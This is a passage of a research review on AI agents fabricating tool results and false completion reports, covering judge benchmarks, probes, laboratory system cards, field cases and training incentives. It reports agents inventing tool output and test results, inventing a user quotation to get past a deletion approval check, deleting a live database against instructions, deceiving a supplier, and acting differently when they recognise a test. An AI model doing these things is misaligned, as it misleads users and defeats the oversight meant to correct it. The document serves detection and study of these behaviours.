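| Tasks | GPT-5-mini without tools | GPT-5-mini with tools | DeepSeek-V3.2 without tools | DeepSeek-V3.2 with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 59.0 | 72.4 | 64.5 | 77.3 |
| PowerPoint | 45.1 | 76.3 | 58.4 | 83.1 |
| Files | 60.4 | 67.5 | 60.3 | 72.6 |
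| Postgres database | 65.5 | 67.3 | 66.3 | 72.7 |

Tools improved both judges by about 13 points overall, but by only 2 and 6 points on database tasks, which are the closest to Advani's refunds and bookings. A stronger model can partly make up for the lack of tools. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 without tools, nearly as high as DeepSeek-V3.2 with them. Shi and colleagues measured whether judges could tell success from failure in general, so their scores do not show how often judges accepted false claims.

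A judge may have access to the evidence and still not follow it. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, gave four judges, including Claude Opus 4.7, the agent's full record and tools to inspect its work. They then added one false sentence saying that an expert had reviewed the run and reached the opposite verdict. This reversed up to 40% of previously correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the tasks. In one run, the judge confirmed that an agent had moved all 200 rows of a database, as requested, but still failed the agent.

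In 67% and 75% of the two Claude judges' harmful reversals, the judge reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note. An agent's own claim of success may be less persuasive than an expert's verdict. On four of the five sets of tasks, the judges were easier to talk into condemning good work than into approving bad work. The note had about half the effect when it appeared as a message in the middle of the run. When Brown and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.6 not to defer to earlier verdicts, harmful reversals fell from 18% to 5%, but the model also became less likely to accept a correct note.

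An ordinary program does not defer in this way. *OpenComputer* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate desktop software, compared two kinds of checker with human verdicts on 120 tasks. A program that read the exact state of the application agreed with the humans on 113 tasks, and a language model that read the agent's record agreed on 95. Someone has to write such a program for each kind of task. A short database query may be enough to check a refund, but a request such as "make these slides clearer" may have no state that a program could test.

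### Probes tested on false completion reports

Probes of a model's internal activity are another way to detect false reports. Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, trained such probes on Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 12B. Some tasks were impossible as stated, for example because the tool for reading a required file was broken, and the rest were solvable. Of 3,210 runs, 940 ended with the agent claiming or implying that it had done an impossible task as requested.

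On new tasks of the same kinds, the probes had AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.93. The best LLM judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, reached 0.83 to 0.84 using the transcripts, so Advani's ceiling of 0.65 does not apply to LLM judges in general. DeepSeek-V3.2 may have scored higher because a broken tool leaves an error message in the transcript, while a refund that never happened may leave nothing.

Part of the probes' score may come from recognising the task, because all the false reports came from impossible tasks and many of the accurate ones came from a separate set of solvable tasks. Consistent with this, the probes did worse without the model's activity at the first step, before any tool had failed. They also transferred poorly to some new kinds of task. On web research, the probe for Qwen3-8B had an AUROC of 0.50, which rose to 0.84 after Xu and colleagues added a few labelled examples.

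Xu and colleagues also used the probes to interrupt agents during a task. When the risk score was high, the harness prompted the agent to review what it had obtained and disclose any gap. Under a neutral prompt, this cut Qwen3-8B's false reports on impossible tasks from 73.6% to 16.4%. They did not run this test on solvable tasks, where the same interruption might make an agent doubt work it had completed.

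A weak detector can also have a high AUROC. *AgentDecept* (2026) describes a probe that detects falsification by agents running on Gemini. The researchers replayed the agents' runs through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and read that model's activity, so the method does not need access to Gemini's internals. The probe had an AUROC of 0.979. When the researchers set its threshold to allow false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the runs with falsification, and at 1% it caught 18.9%. AUROC averages over every possible threshold, including those that produce too many false alarms to be useful. Even 2% is high for a long task. If the errors were independent, nearly two thirds of honest 50-turn runs would set off at least one false alarm.

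## Reports from laboratories, outside testers and users

Benchmarks do not show how often people encounter fabricated results in ordinary use. Some evidence comes from outside testers, the laboratories that build the models, and users who noticed that an agent's account was wrong. These groups had very different access to records of what the agent did, which limits what each can establish.

### Transluce's test of o3

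The research organisation Transluce had access to OpenAI's o3 model before its release. In *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, published in April 2025, it described more than 1,000 conversations that people and automated investigators held with the model. The model had no tools and could not run code, but in 71 transcripts it claimed to have run code on a laptop.

When users challenged such claims, o3 often defended them. In one conversation it gave a large number that it said a program had generated and tested as prime. After the user showed that the number was not prime, o3 said it had miscopied the number from the program's output.

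Transluce had the full conversations and knew that the model had no code tool, so these claims were certainly false. The 71 transcripts do not show how often this happens in ordinary use, because the investigators were looking for this behaviour and steered conversations towards it. Unlike the model Transluce tested, the version of o3 that OpenAI released in ChatGPT could run code. Transluce suspected that OpenAI's training methods were partly responsible for the false claims.

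o3 is now several generations old, but newer models occasionally do the same thing. An example appears in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two names for one model with different safeguards. A system card is the report that a laboratory publishes with a new model. In a chat without any tool for running code, an early version of the model wrote two strategies for the computer opponent in a browser game. It then told the user, "in my runs v2 wins decisively". There had been no runs.

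Anthropic examined that passage with a natural language autoencoder, a tool that turns a model's internal activity into short written descriptions. The descriptions included the statement that the model "never actually ran it in the session". The company found something similar in Claude Mythos 5, which described an image in detail although the conversation contained only a placeholder.

These descriptions are weak evidence of intent, even though they come from the moment of the false statement. Anthropic warns in the Mythos 5 card that the autoencoder can itself hallucinate. Its descriptions show that the model associated the situation with fabrication, but not that it reasoned about deceiving anyone. Anthropic also ran the tool mostly on transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged as concerning, so the examples give little indication of how common this is.

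### Summaries of failed coding sessions

For the card it published with Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic tested whether models disclose failures without being asked. It used transcripts of coding sessions from earlier training runs. Each contained a clear failure, such as failing tests, a requested feature that the agent had not built, or a design decision it had made without approval.

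They put the transcript into the model's context as if the session were its own, then added a message asking it to summarize the work as either a status report or the description for a proposed code change. Some versions of the message were neutral, and others began with praise for doing "a great job". They counted a summary as dishonest if it didn't tell the user about the failures.

Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a review of the card for software engineers, reports dishonest summary rates of 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 4.6% for Claude Fable 5. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.8 did slightly better than Claude Fable 5, and every other Claude model in the test did much worse.

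The 65.2% comes from transcripts that Anthropic had selected, in which the model that did the work went on to mislead the user. These sessions were likely to lead another model to do the same, so the figure does not mean that Sonnet 4.6 misled users about two thirds of its coding work. The measure also counts misleading omissions as dishonest, such as a summary that lists five real changes and leaves out a failing test, even though it contains no false statement.

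The low figure for Fable 5 also calls for caution, because the transcripts were shorter than those of similar failures in real use and the evidence of failure was easy to see. The same model made false claims far more often in Smyth and colleagues' file reviews, where an agent has to keep track of what it has not read. Anthropic describes its own tests of this kind as "toy" evaluations that predict behaviour in long sessions less well, and says such failures are most likely in long sessions.

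A change in measurement probably does not explain the fall from 65.2% to 4.6%, since both models received the same kind of transcript and the same request. Anthropic believes that the relative scores predict behaviour in real use, but it does not publish a comparison that would show this.

In a related test, models received a small program and a flawed dataset. In one case, two of 42 user records had no age, and the program counted both ages as zero. Claude Opus 4.8 corrected the calculation and told the user. Claude Mythos 5 kept the zeros, called them a "convention" of the existing program, and mentioned that they lowered the results. Both models noticed and reported the flaw in every such test, but a user who skimmed Mythos 5's answer could easily have used the wrong average.

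### Requests for missing tools

The test in the June card closest to measuring fabricated tool results consists of 500 prompts, each a request to run code, read a file, run a shell command or query a database. The model has no tool for the task, and nothing in the prompt indicates that it does. The honest response is to tell the user that the tool is unavailable. Anthropic counted a response as a hallucination when the model made up a tool's output and led the user to believe that the tool had run.

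| Model | Prompts without a hallucination | Approximate number with one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95% | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89% | 55 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 87% | 65 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 85% | 75 |

Anthropic built this set from prompts on which an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, had hallucinated. The set is therefore harder than a random sample of such requests, so the rates are probably higher than users would see. The selection also puts Opus 4.6 at a disadvantage, so comparing newer models with it would exaggerate their progress.

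Mythos 5 was the newest model in the table but did worse than Opus 4.8. It also did worse on prompts that refer to something absent, such as a file the user never attached. It avoided inventing the missing item 82% of the time, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic connects both results to a general tendency to attempt an answer, which led to more correct answers on questions of fact but more inventions when the necessary tool or document was missing.

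Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani also found invented results when they took away an agent's tools. But their instructions required the agent to use tools, which may have made it less likely to admit that the tools were missing. Anthropic's prompts included no such instruction, and the newer models still invented output in a minority of cases.

An agent that controls a computer can act on something it made up, as well as report it. Anthropic tests for this with tasks that cannot be done as described, such as forwarding an email that does not exist. The agent should report the problem. It fails if it works around the problem instead, for example by writing the missing email and sending it. Mythos 5 used such workarounds slightly more often than Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8. The recipient of such an email would have no reason to doubt it, and a check of the final state would find a sent message.

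### False reports during training

Laboratories can also search the many runs that a model produces during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful attempts at tasks. Anthropic used an automated classifier to flag runs in which the model's final report contradicted what the model had done. To compare models fairly, Anthropic looked at tasks that all of them had trained on.

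The rates on these tasks were 0.59% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.46% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Later models had rates between 0.16% and 0.30%, with Mythos 5.1 at 0.18%, or about one episode in 550. Most of the improvement therefore came after the two oldest models, with no clear sign of further progress among the newer ones.

The true rates are probably higher, because Anthropic designed the classifier to flag only clear cases. The figures also describe models during training, not the finished products. Their main strengths are the size of the sample and Anthropic's access to each episode's tool calls and the model's written reasoning, which a user often cannot see.

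Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports instances of made-up program output, file contents and citations for work that Opus 5 had not done, but gives no rate for them. Anthropic found these by having a model summarise about 1.5 million training episodes and having various Claude models read roughly 400 transcripts in full.

The clearest problem was confident answers that the reasoning did not support. In one episode, Opus 5 had to work out how a pattern would look on a folded cube. It reasoned that B was the usual answer to such puzzles and chose B. It then told the user that only one option kept the diagonal lines consistent at the shared edges, as if it had checked. No tool was involved, so someone reviewing only the tool calls would have found nothing wrong.

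### Monitoring of internal use

When Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Opus 5 before release, it found that fewer than 0.01% of completions misrepresented how the model had reached its answer. In the published example, a multiple-choice question asked for a company's working capital. The model calculated $3,300, which was not one of the options. It guessed that the answer key said $3,600 and presented that figure as the result of its calculation. Its reasoning shows that it deliberately left out a number that would have exposed the mismatch.

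The low percentage is easy to misread because it is a share of completions, which are single outputs of the model, and an agent produces many in one session. The figure includes only cases that were at least as serious as the example and that the monitoring caught. The monitored traffic also contains some evaluations, as the example shows.

User feedback on the same model is harder to quantify but less reassuring. Anthropic reports that problems of this kind were not a major theme, but some staff complained of unsupported claims, some based on data the model had made up, often followed by theatrical retractions. Early outside users also mentioned fabricated data.

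Anthropic asked Claude Mythos 5 to compare a draft of this assessment with its internal discussions. According to the model's review, the draft understated internal measurements of how often Opus 5 made confident claims and later withdrew them. The review also cited signs that Opus 5 passed on claims from other agents without checking them. Anthropic called the review broadly reasonable and revised the draft, but its published account of the user feedback gives no figure for the retractions.

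Monitoring of Fable 5.1 found a different kind of fabrication, in which the model made up messages from users. In one session, the harness would not delete anything without the user's explicit approval, so the agent invented a quotation in which the user asked it to bypass the limit. In another, an agent had to count alerts that had gone without a human response. It claimed that a user, whose name it also made up, had praised it, and it reset the count. Anthropic puts the first kind of behaviour at under 0.01% of monitored completions and the second at under 0.001%.

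Such cases are easy to check against the session log, because the harness records what the user typed. These cases also show that a fabricated result can do harm before anyone reads the agent's report. An approval check offers little protection if it accepts the agent's account of what the user said.

*Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), a commentary on the June card, describes more of Anthropic's evidence, drawn from 886 real sessions of internal use. Six failures recurred in these sessions, including presenting guesses as facts and skipping checks that would have taken almost no effort. A collection like this helps identify what goes wrong, but it does not show in what share of ordinary sessions these failures occur.

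In all of this work, Anthropic holds the logs, runs the monitors and chooses which examples to publish, so outsiders cannot count the cases themselves. There is little reason to suspect that it hides the problem, since its system cards include many unflattering examples.

### Simulated audits and awareness of being tested

For each new model, Anthropic also runs an audit in which another model invents situations and tries to provoke bad behaviour. The audit of Mythos 5.1 consisted of about 4,100 sessions. Claude Mythos 5 scored them on several dozen points, including whether Mythos 5.1 claimed that a task was complete or verified when it was not, and whether it misrepresented files, tool outputs or earlier messages. Mythos 5.1 did better than previous models on both of these points.

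Anthropic cautions that the scores mean little in absolute terms, because they depend on the mix of situations. Their purpose is to compare models.

The comparison assumes that a model behaves the same whether or not it recognises a test. To check this, Anthropic suppressed patterns in Mythos 5's internal activity associated with being tested or observed. It used 200 audit scenarios, favouring those in which models tend to mention being tested. Suppressing one of three such patterns made the model mention tests less often and deceive users more often. In the transcripts with the largest effects, the model often identified a problem in its reasoning but left it out of its answer.

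The other two patterns had smaller and less consistent effects, and suppressing any of the three may change more than the model's awareness of being tested, so the experiment is only suggestive. If its result holds, the audits make models look somewhat more honest than they are in real work.

According to the card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's tools found signs in 43% of audit transcripts that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a choice it made, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (November 2026), cheema cites this figure and points out that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how this changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. A drop in false completion claims from one model to the next could therefore partly reflect better recognition of tests.

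### OpenAI's rates for user conversations

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of those from GPT-5's reasoning version were deceptive, on a large set of conversations representative of ChatGPT traffic. OpenAI called a response deceptive if it misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions. These rates therefore include false claims about tools, but also answers that sound more certain than the reasoning behind them.

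The company also removed the images from a set of questions about charts. o3 answered as if it could see the missing image 86.7% of the time, and GPT-5 did so 9% of the time. This result is consistent with the first, but it also shows how much the rate depends on the situation. A model that rarely misleads users in ordinary conversation may do so most of the time when an expected input is missing.

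OpenAI holds the conversations, and readers have to rely on its monitor's judgement of which responses were deceptive. The figures are mainly of historical interest to users in late 2026.

OpenAI added a general warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 9, six days after publication, that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". The company advised readers to consider the results alongside the remaining failures, the signs that the model recognises tests, and the limits of its monitoring.

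### AI Village

In the AI Village, a public experiment run by the non-profit Sage, agents from several companies each have a computer and work on open-ended goals, such as raising money for charity. They share a group chat and can send email. Anyone can watch and replay their sessions.

In *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, published in late 2025, Shoshannah Tekofsky reviewed what AI agents told people. Over two weeks, four Claude models sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. Most of the emails contained factual errors or invented claims. Many reached nobody because the agents had made up most of the addresses.

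The organisers separately searched more than 100,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning. They found several dozen cases in which an agent wrote that it would make something up and then did. These written plans are the clearest evidence of deliberate falsehood, but they are rare in the record.

Agents can deceive outsiders to reach a goal. The company Andon Labs had Claude Fable 5 run a simulated vending-machine business and told it that the least profitable competitors would be shut down. According to Anthropic, the agent falsely told a supplier that another distributor had quoted lower prices. This was a bargaining tactic, and the shutdown warning gave the agent a strong reason to use it.

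The AI Village has better public records than most field cases, so a reader can compare an agent's email with what the agent had done on its computer. However, the rate of false emails is specific to the goals those agents were given and to the 2025 models used. Agents that have to promote a project to strangers have more opportunities to exaggerate than agents that fix software.

### The Replit case

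In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin posted updates as he built an application with an agent from Replit, a company that offers tools for writing and hosting software. Lemkin had told the agent to make no more changes, but it deleted the application's live database. The agent then said that the data could not be restored, but the restore function worked when Lemkin tried it.

Lemkin also reported that the agent had misreported test results and created a database of some 4,000 people who did not exist. The invented people were recorded in the system itself, so another program or agent could have mistaken them for real customers.

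The public has Lemkin's posts and screenshots but not the server logs, which Replit holds. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and confirmed that the agent had deleted the data, so the deletion is well established. The accusation about the tests relies more on Lemkin's account and on the agent's admissions when he confronted it, and such admissions are weak evidence. The agent's false statement about restoring the data may have been a guess about a feature it had not checked.

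### Cancelled calls in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can make several tool calls at once. If one fails, the harness may cancel the others and return an error for each. Some users have reported that the agent then carried on as though the cancelled calls had succeeded, and described results that no tool had returned.

These reports are easier to check than most complaints about agents because Claude Code saves a record of each session on the user's computer. The user can compare the cancelled call with the agent's description of its result. If the record is complete and no other call returned the same information, the agent fabricated the result.

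In the user reports, a cancelled call comes back with an error, but in Sethi and colleagues' experiment an error nearly always led the agent to report honestly. Unlike the agent in that experiment, an agent in Claude Code may receive several results together, some genuine and some missing, and could lose track of which calls had returned anything. The user reports cannot confirm this explanation, because nobody varied the number of calls while keeping the rest of the task the same.

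The reports also don't show how often agents fabricate results. People file a report when they notice a fault, and nobody counts the sessions in which the agent repeated a cancelled call instead of inventing its result. Invented results that looked plausible may have gone unnoticed.

### Comparing the companies' figures

The published rates range from below 0.01% to 70%, even for models from one company.

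| Model | What the laboratory counted | Where it looked | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Seriously misleading accounts of how the model reached an answer | Completions in internal use | Below 0.01% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Final reports that clearly contradict the model's actions | Training episodes | 0.18% |
| GPT-5 | Responses that misrepresent reasoning or actions | Conversations resembling ChatGPT traffic | 2.1% |
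| Claude Fable 5 | Summaries that leave out failures | Selected coding sessions | 4.6% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Invented tool output | Selected requests for missing tools | 13% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Use of a leaked answer without telling the user | Coding tasks with the solution left in the files | 70.1% |

Comparing the first and third rows isn't a fair test of whether Claude Opus 5 is more honest than GPT-5, even though GPT-5's figure is over 200 times as high. OpenAI counted a wider range of misleading responses, in conversations with a different purpose, and Anthropic counted only cases above a certain severity.

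Two companies could also run the same test and get different scores, because scores depend on the settings. Fortune (2026) reports that the scores OpenAI announced for GPT-6 Astra were the highest at any effort level, the amount of computation the model may use on a task. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune that the model's system card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations.

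Comparisons between models from one company are more reliable when the test, the judge and the settings stay the same. Anthropic's own tests indicate that Fable 5 summarizes failed coding sessions much better than Sonnet 4.6, and that Mythos 5 reports missing tools less often than Opus 4.8, though this second difference is smaller.

To compare companies, an outsider has to give all their models the same tasks, as Smyth and colleagues did with their file reviews. But they had about 95 runs per model, so the gap in false claims between Claude Fable 5 (39%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (34%) could easily be chance.

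## Why training can reward fabrication

Developers train many agents with reinforcement learning on outcomes. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the result, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in high-scoring attempts. If some of those attempts contain an invented tool result, training reinforces the invention along with everything else the model did.

A common version of this method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model attempts the same task several times, and the software compares each attempt's score with the group's average. Training then makes attempts that scored above the average more likely and those that scored below it less likely. An honest report of failure can therefore become less likely without any explicit penalty, because another attempt at the same task scored higher.

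### The incentive argument

Suppose an agent has to look up an account balance and the tool returns nothing usable. Training favours an invented balance only if three conditions hold.

Training can reward fabrication only if the grader judges the answer without checking the execution trace. Comparing an answer with a key takes less work than reading a long trace. In many coding tasks, however, the grader runs its own tests on the files the agent leaves behind and ignores the closing message. A false claim in that message doesn't affect the reward, so training does little to keep the message accurate.

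For training to reward fabrication, an honest report of failure must also score no better than a wrong answer. An ordinary right-or-wrong grader gives "I could not retrieve the balance" a zero because it does not match the answer key.

Finally, training rewards fabrication only if the grader sometimes accepts the made-up result. An agent will almost never guess an exact account balance, so it has little to gain from inventing one when the grader knows the correct figure. A guess that all tests passed is much more likely to be right, especially if the agent's code usually works. A language model that grades without an answer key may accept any plausible figure. Fabrication should therefore be most common where results are easy to guess or hard to check.

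Let p be the probability that an invented answer passes. A pass earns 1 point, an honest report of failure earns 0, and a wrong answer loses c points. Inventing an answer then earns p − (1 − p)c points on average, which is more than reporting failure earns when p is greater than c/(1 + c). If wrong answers carry no penalty, inventing an answer scores higher on average whenever it has any chance of passing. At p = 0.2, inventing an answer earns an average of 0.2 points with no penalty, 0 points with a penalty of 0.25, and −0.2 points with a penalty of 0.5.

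GRPO turns this average into a change in behaviour. Suppose that in ten attempts at the balance query, the agent admits failure five times and invents a balance five times, and one invention passes. With no penalty, the group's average score is 0.1, so the successful invention is 0.9 above average and the other nine attempts are each 0.1 below. These differences add up to +0.5 for the inventions and −0.5 for the honest reports, so training makes inventing more likely even though four of the five inventions failed. If none had passed, all ten attempts would have scored zero and the group would have had no effect on training.

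The penalty needed to remove the gain is p/(1 − p), which rises steeply:

| Chance that an invented answer passes | Penalty at which inventing breaks even |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 |
| 20% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 80% | 4 |
| 90% | 9 |

Suppose an agent's code passes its tests 80% of the time, and training gives 1 point for correctly claiming that the tests passed and 0 for admitting that they were not run. Claiming a pass without running the tests then earns more on average than admitting it, unless a false claim loses more than 4 points. A penalty that large would also apply to honest mistakes, and the model might stop attempting hard tasks.

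Developers could instead give partial credit for admitting failure, but this has a similar drawback. If an admission earned a third of a point and wrong answers earned zero, the model would score higher on average by giving up on any task it solves less than a third of the time. A grader that checks the trace avoids this trade-off because it lowers the chance that a fabricated result passes.

The arithmetic shows when training would reward fabrication, but not how often it does. Anthropic counted false reports in its training runs, but the published rates do not include how many of those runs earned a reward.

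### Grading that gives no credit for "I don't know"

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes the same argument about questions of fact. It shows that if a correct answer earns one point and any other response earns zero, abstaining is never the best choice, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. A later version appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

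"Why Language Models Hallucinate", a 2025 paper, examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine was SWE-bench, which tests whether an agent's change to a program passes a set of tests. The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit, but its scale may still rank an admission of ignorance below a fair answer with invented details. Four of the ten use language models as graders, and these graders may sometimes accept a made-up answer.

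Kalai and colleagues propose that each question state a confidence threshold t, with a penalty of t/(1 − t) for wrong answers. This is the break-even formula from the table with t in place of p. A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of 1 and a threshold of 90% a penalty of 9. (The 2025 paper lists a penalty of 2 for 75%, but its formula gives 3.)

Ravikumar (2026) points out in *The Missing "I Don't Know"* that a benchmark, unlike a training reward, changes a model's behaviour directly only if developers also train on it. Otherwise it influences which models they release. Ravikumar also cites an index that subtracts a point for each wrong answer and gives zero for abstaining. Only three of 36 models scored above zero, so the other 33 gave at least as many wrong answers as right ones.

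The argument also applies to agents with tools. If a search turns up nothing useful, right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess. But a confidence threshold would not stop all fabricated tool results. An agent that is 95% sure its code works could meet a 90% threshold and report that the tests passed without running them. To discourage this, the grader has to check whether the agent ran the tests.

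### Reasoning training and missing tools

In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested whether training a model to reason makes it hallucinate more about tools. They wrote two queries for each of 296 tools. In one condition, the user asks for a tool by name and the model has no tools. In the other, the user describes a task and the model has only an irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. DeepSeek-R1 judged the responses.

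Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on synthetic tasks that required tools. They used two versions of the training, one in which the model wrote out its reasoning before calling a tool and one in which it did not.

| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Hallucination with no tools | Hallucination with an irrelevant tool | Score on the training tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
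| Trained without written reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained with written reasoning | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |

Both hallucination rates also rose when Yin and colleagues trained the model only on school mathematics problems, so a habit of calling tools cannot be the whole cause. The model's general ability to follow instructions declined only slightly after the tool training with written reasoning, from 62.4 to 59.8 on one standard test.

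These percentages measure a broader category than fabricated tool results. The judge counted a hallucination if the model claimed that the missing tool existed, tried to call it, used the irrelevant tool, or answered the question directly. In one example, the model fabricated a result, saying it had used a restaurant tool and giving the address as "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA". Just trying to call the same tool would also have counted, and Yin and colleagues do not report the two separately. In the irrelevant-tool condition, the instructions also told the model to make function calls, so much of the 100% may be bad calls rather than fabricated results.

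The comparison in the table also does not fully isolate the effect of written reasoning. The version with written reasoning gained 0.23 on the training tasks, while the version without it gained 0.06. The first version's larger rise in hallucination could therefore reflect how much training changed it, rather than the reasoning itself. Comparing the two versions at equal training-task scores would help separate these explanations.

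Yin and colleagues also compared existing models with their reasoning versions, and the reasoning version hallucinated more often in every pair. With no tools available, the hallucination rate rose from 3.4% to 29.4% for a small Qwen3 model, from 10.8% for DeepSeek-V3 to 17.6% for DeepSeek-R1, and from 1.0% to 4.4% for Kimi K2. The cleanest comparison uses one model with its reasoning switched on or off. Switching it on raised the rate from 5.1% to 8.8% for Qwen3-32B and from 4.1% to 5.4% for Qwen3-8B, though the Qwen3-8B increase amounts to only about four more responses out of 296. The increases are usually far smaller than in the model that Yin and colleagues trained themselves.

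They looked for a mechanism by comparing the model's internal activity before and after training, on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. After the mathematics training, similarity stayed above 0.9 for mathematics questions but fell below 0.75 in some layers for questions about tools. This suggested that reasoning training disturbs whatever the model uses to handle tools. But after the tool training, activity changed by similar amounts for both kinds of question, so the disturbance is not specific to tools. The measurements also do not show that the disturbance causes hallucination.

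Reinforcement learning on tool use does not always make a model's tool calls less reliable. In *Reducing Tool Hallucination via Reliability Alignment* (2024), Xu, Zhu and colleagues measured how many of a model's tool calls were faulty, for example because the model chose an unsuitable tool or made up an argument. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rate was 50.8% at the start, 50.5% after training with a reward for each whole run, and 52.9% after training with rewards for individual steps. This measure covers only the tool calls, so the model's answers could still have become less honest.

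Ravikumar also cites research that tested models on questions they should decline to answer. Reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average, which agrees with Yin and colleagues' findings, but the average comes from only two pairs of models.

### Explanations that do not depend on the reward

People discussing code often write "I ran the tests and they pass." A model trained to predict human text will learn that this sentence often follows a request to fix a bug, even though the text rarely includes the test run itself. The model could then write the sentence even if it was never rewarded for doing so.

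In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. Kalai and colleagues show that the model will make errors even if all the text is accurate, because some facts follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, they expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. The result of a particular user's test run does not appear in the data at all, so a model that reports a result without running the test may also get it wrong.

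Fine-tuning on examples can have a similar effect. When Xu and colleagues increased the number of example tool-use runs from 1,000 to 5,000, the model completed more tasks but did not make faulty calls less often. They suspect the faulty calls persisted because the examples included few tasks that could not be completed.

Another explanation is that the model imitates a human assistant and invents details to fit the role. One o3 user argued for this after the model said it had spent a weekend reading documents that it had processed in 36 seconds. The claim could not have fooled the user and had no benefit for the model, but a person given the same task might have said it truthfully. o3's claims to have run code on a laptop could have the same origin. Training could still have rewarded such claims, because a grader may have preferred answers that sounded like careful human work.

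A model may also lack the information it needs to explain its earlier answers. OpenAI's reasoning models did not keep their written reasoning from one turn of a conversation to the next. When a user asked o3 how it had obtained a number in an earlier turn, the model could no longer read its reasoning from that turn, so it had to admit this or make up an account. Transluce suggested this as one cause of o3's false explanations. The missing reasoning explains the excuses o3 made when challenged better than it explains the original claim.

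Fabrication can also come from the harness, as with the missing stop sequence in Gurram's experiment, or from the prompt. Sethi and colleagues cut dishonest answers to 0.87% without training by having the model state whether retrieval had succeeded. When they only added an instruction to check the tool result, the rate was 6.54%. Giving the model an explicit way to report failure apparently helped more than reminding it to check.

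Training could still have played a part despite these results. A model that has learned to always give an answer might need explicit permission to report failure.

### Deliberative alignment

Halstead and Westover propose a more specific version of the incentive argument. OpenAI trained its o-series models with a method called deliberative alignment. The model first learns from examples of reasoning about OpenAI's written rules, then from reinforcement learning, in which a reward model scores its answers without access to its reasoning. If the user asks for a particular method and the model takes a shortcut, the model may score higher by claiming to have followed the method than by admitting the shortcut.

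Halstead and Westover tested this by asking models to carry out a short program by hand and then report whether they had skipped any steps. The program factors 6,340,427 (1,861 × 3,407) by trying one divisor after another. They compared o1 with o1-preview, which they believed had been trained without the reinforcement learning stage.

| Model | Attempts | Falsely claimed to have followed the program | Admitted that it had not |
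|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 151 | 61 | 60 |
| o1 | 150 | 123 | 3 |

These are totals over five versions of the prompt. The percentages in the post's text, 6.7% and 27%, do not match its own counts.

The difference is large, but Halstead and Westover acknowledge that o1 may have had other additional training. They also suggest that the request was so unreasonable that a model might take it as an invitation to pretend. No tool was involved, so the experiment tested false claims about a method, which are similar to fabricated tool results but not the same.

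The prompt for o3-mini contained a comment implying that the number was prime, and o3-mini usually reported that it was. Without the comment, it still gave the wrong answer but falsely claimed to have done a full search much less often. Halstead and Westover think the comment made the model more confident that a full search would give the same answer. This fits the incentive argument, because o3-mini made the false claim more often when the prompt suggested that its answer would pass.

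They predict that models trained with more computation under this method will make such claims more often. OpenAI found fewer deceptive responses from GPT-5 than from o3, but this does not refute the prediction, since OpenAI may have changed much else between the two models.

### Telling the causes apart

Each explanation predicts a different result if researchers change one thing and keep the rest the same.

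| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Reward for outcomes | Fabrication rises during training with a grader that sees only answers, but not with one that also checks the trace |
| Imitation of human text | The model fabricates as often before reinforcement learning as after it |
| Role-play | Fabrication falls when the prompt describes the assistant as software with a fixed list of abilities |
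| Reasoning hidden from later turns | False explanations become rare when the model can still read its earlier reasoning |
| Harness or prompt | Fabrication disappears when only the software or instructions change |

Several of these causes probably operate together. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct already hallucinated on 34.8% of the requests for missing tools before Yin and colleagues trained it, so their training amplified an existing behaviour. However, the model had already been trained for chat, and that earlier training may have contributed. Results from Gurram and from Sethi and colleagues show that software and instructions strongly affect how often users encounter the behaviour.

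Yin and colleagues' experiments come closest to testing the incentive argument, but they did not vary what the grader could see. A more direct test would be to train copies of one model on the same tasks, some of them impossible, and let only half of the graders check the traces.

### Whether written reasoning helps

In Kaynar and colleagues' study, agents fabricated more often when they could not write out their reasoning. But in Advani's data, the reasoning model Qwen3-Max-Thinking had the highest rate of false success.

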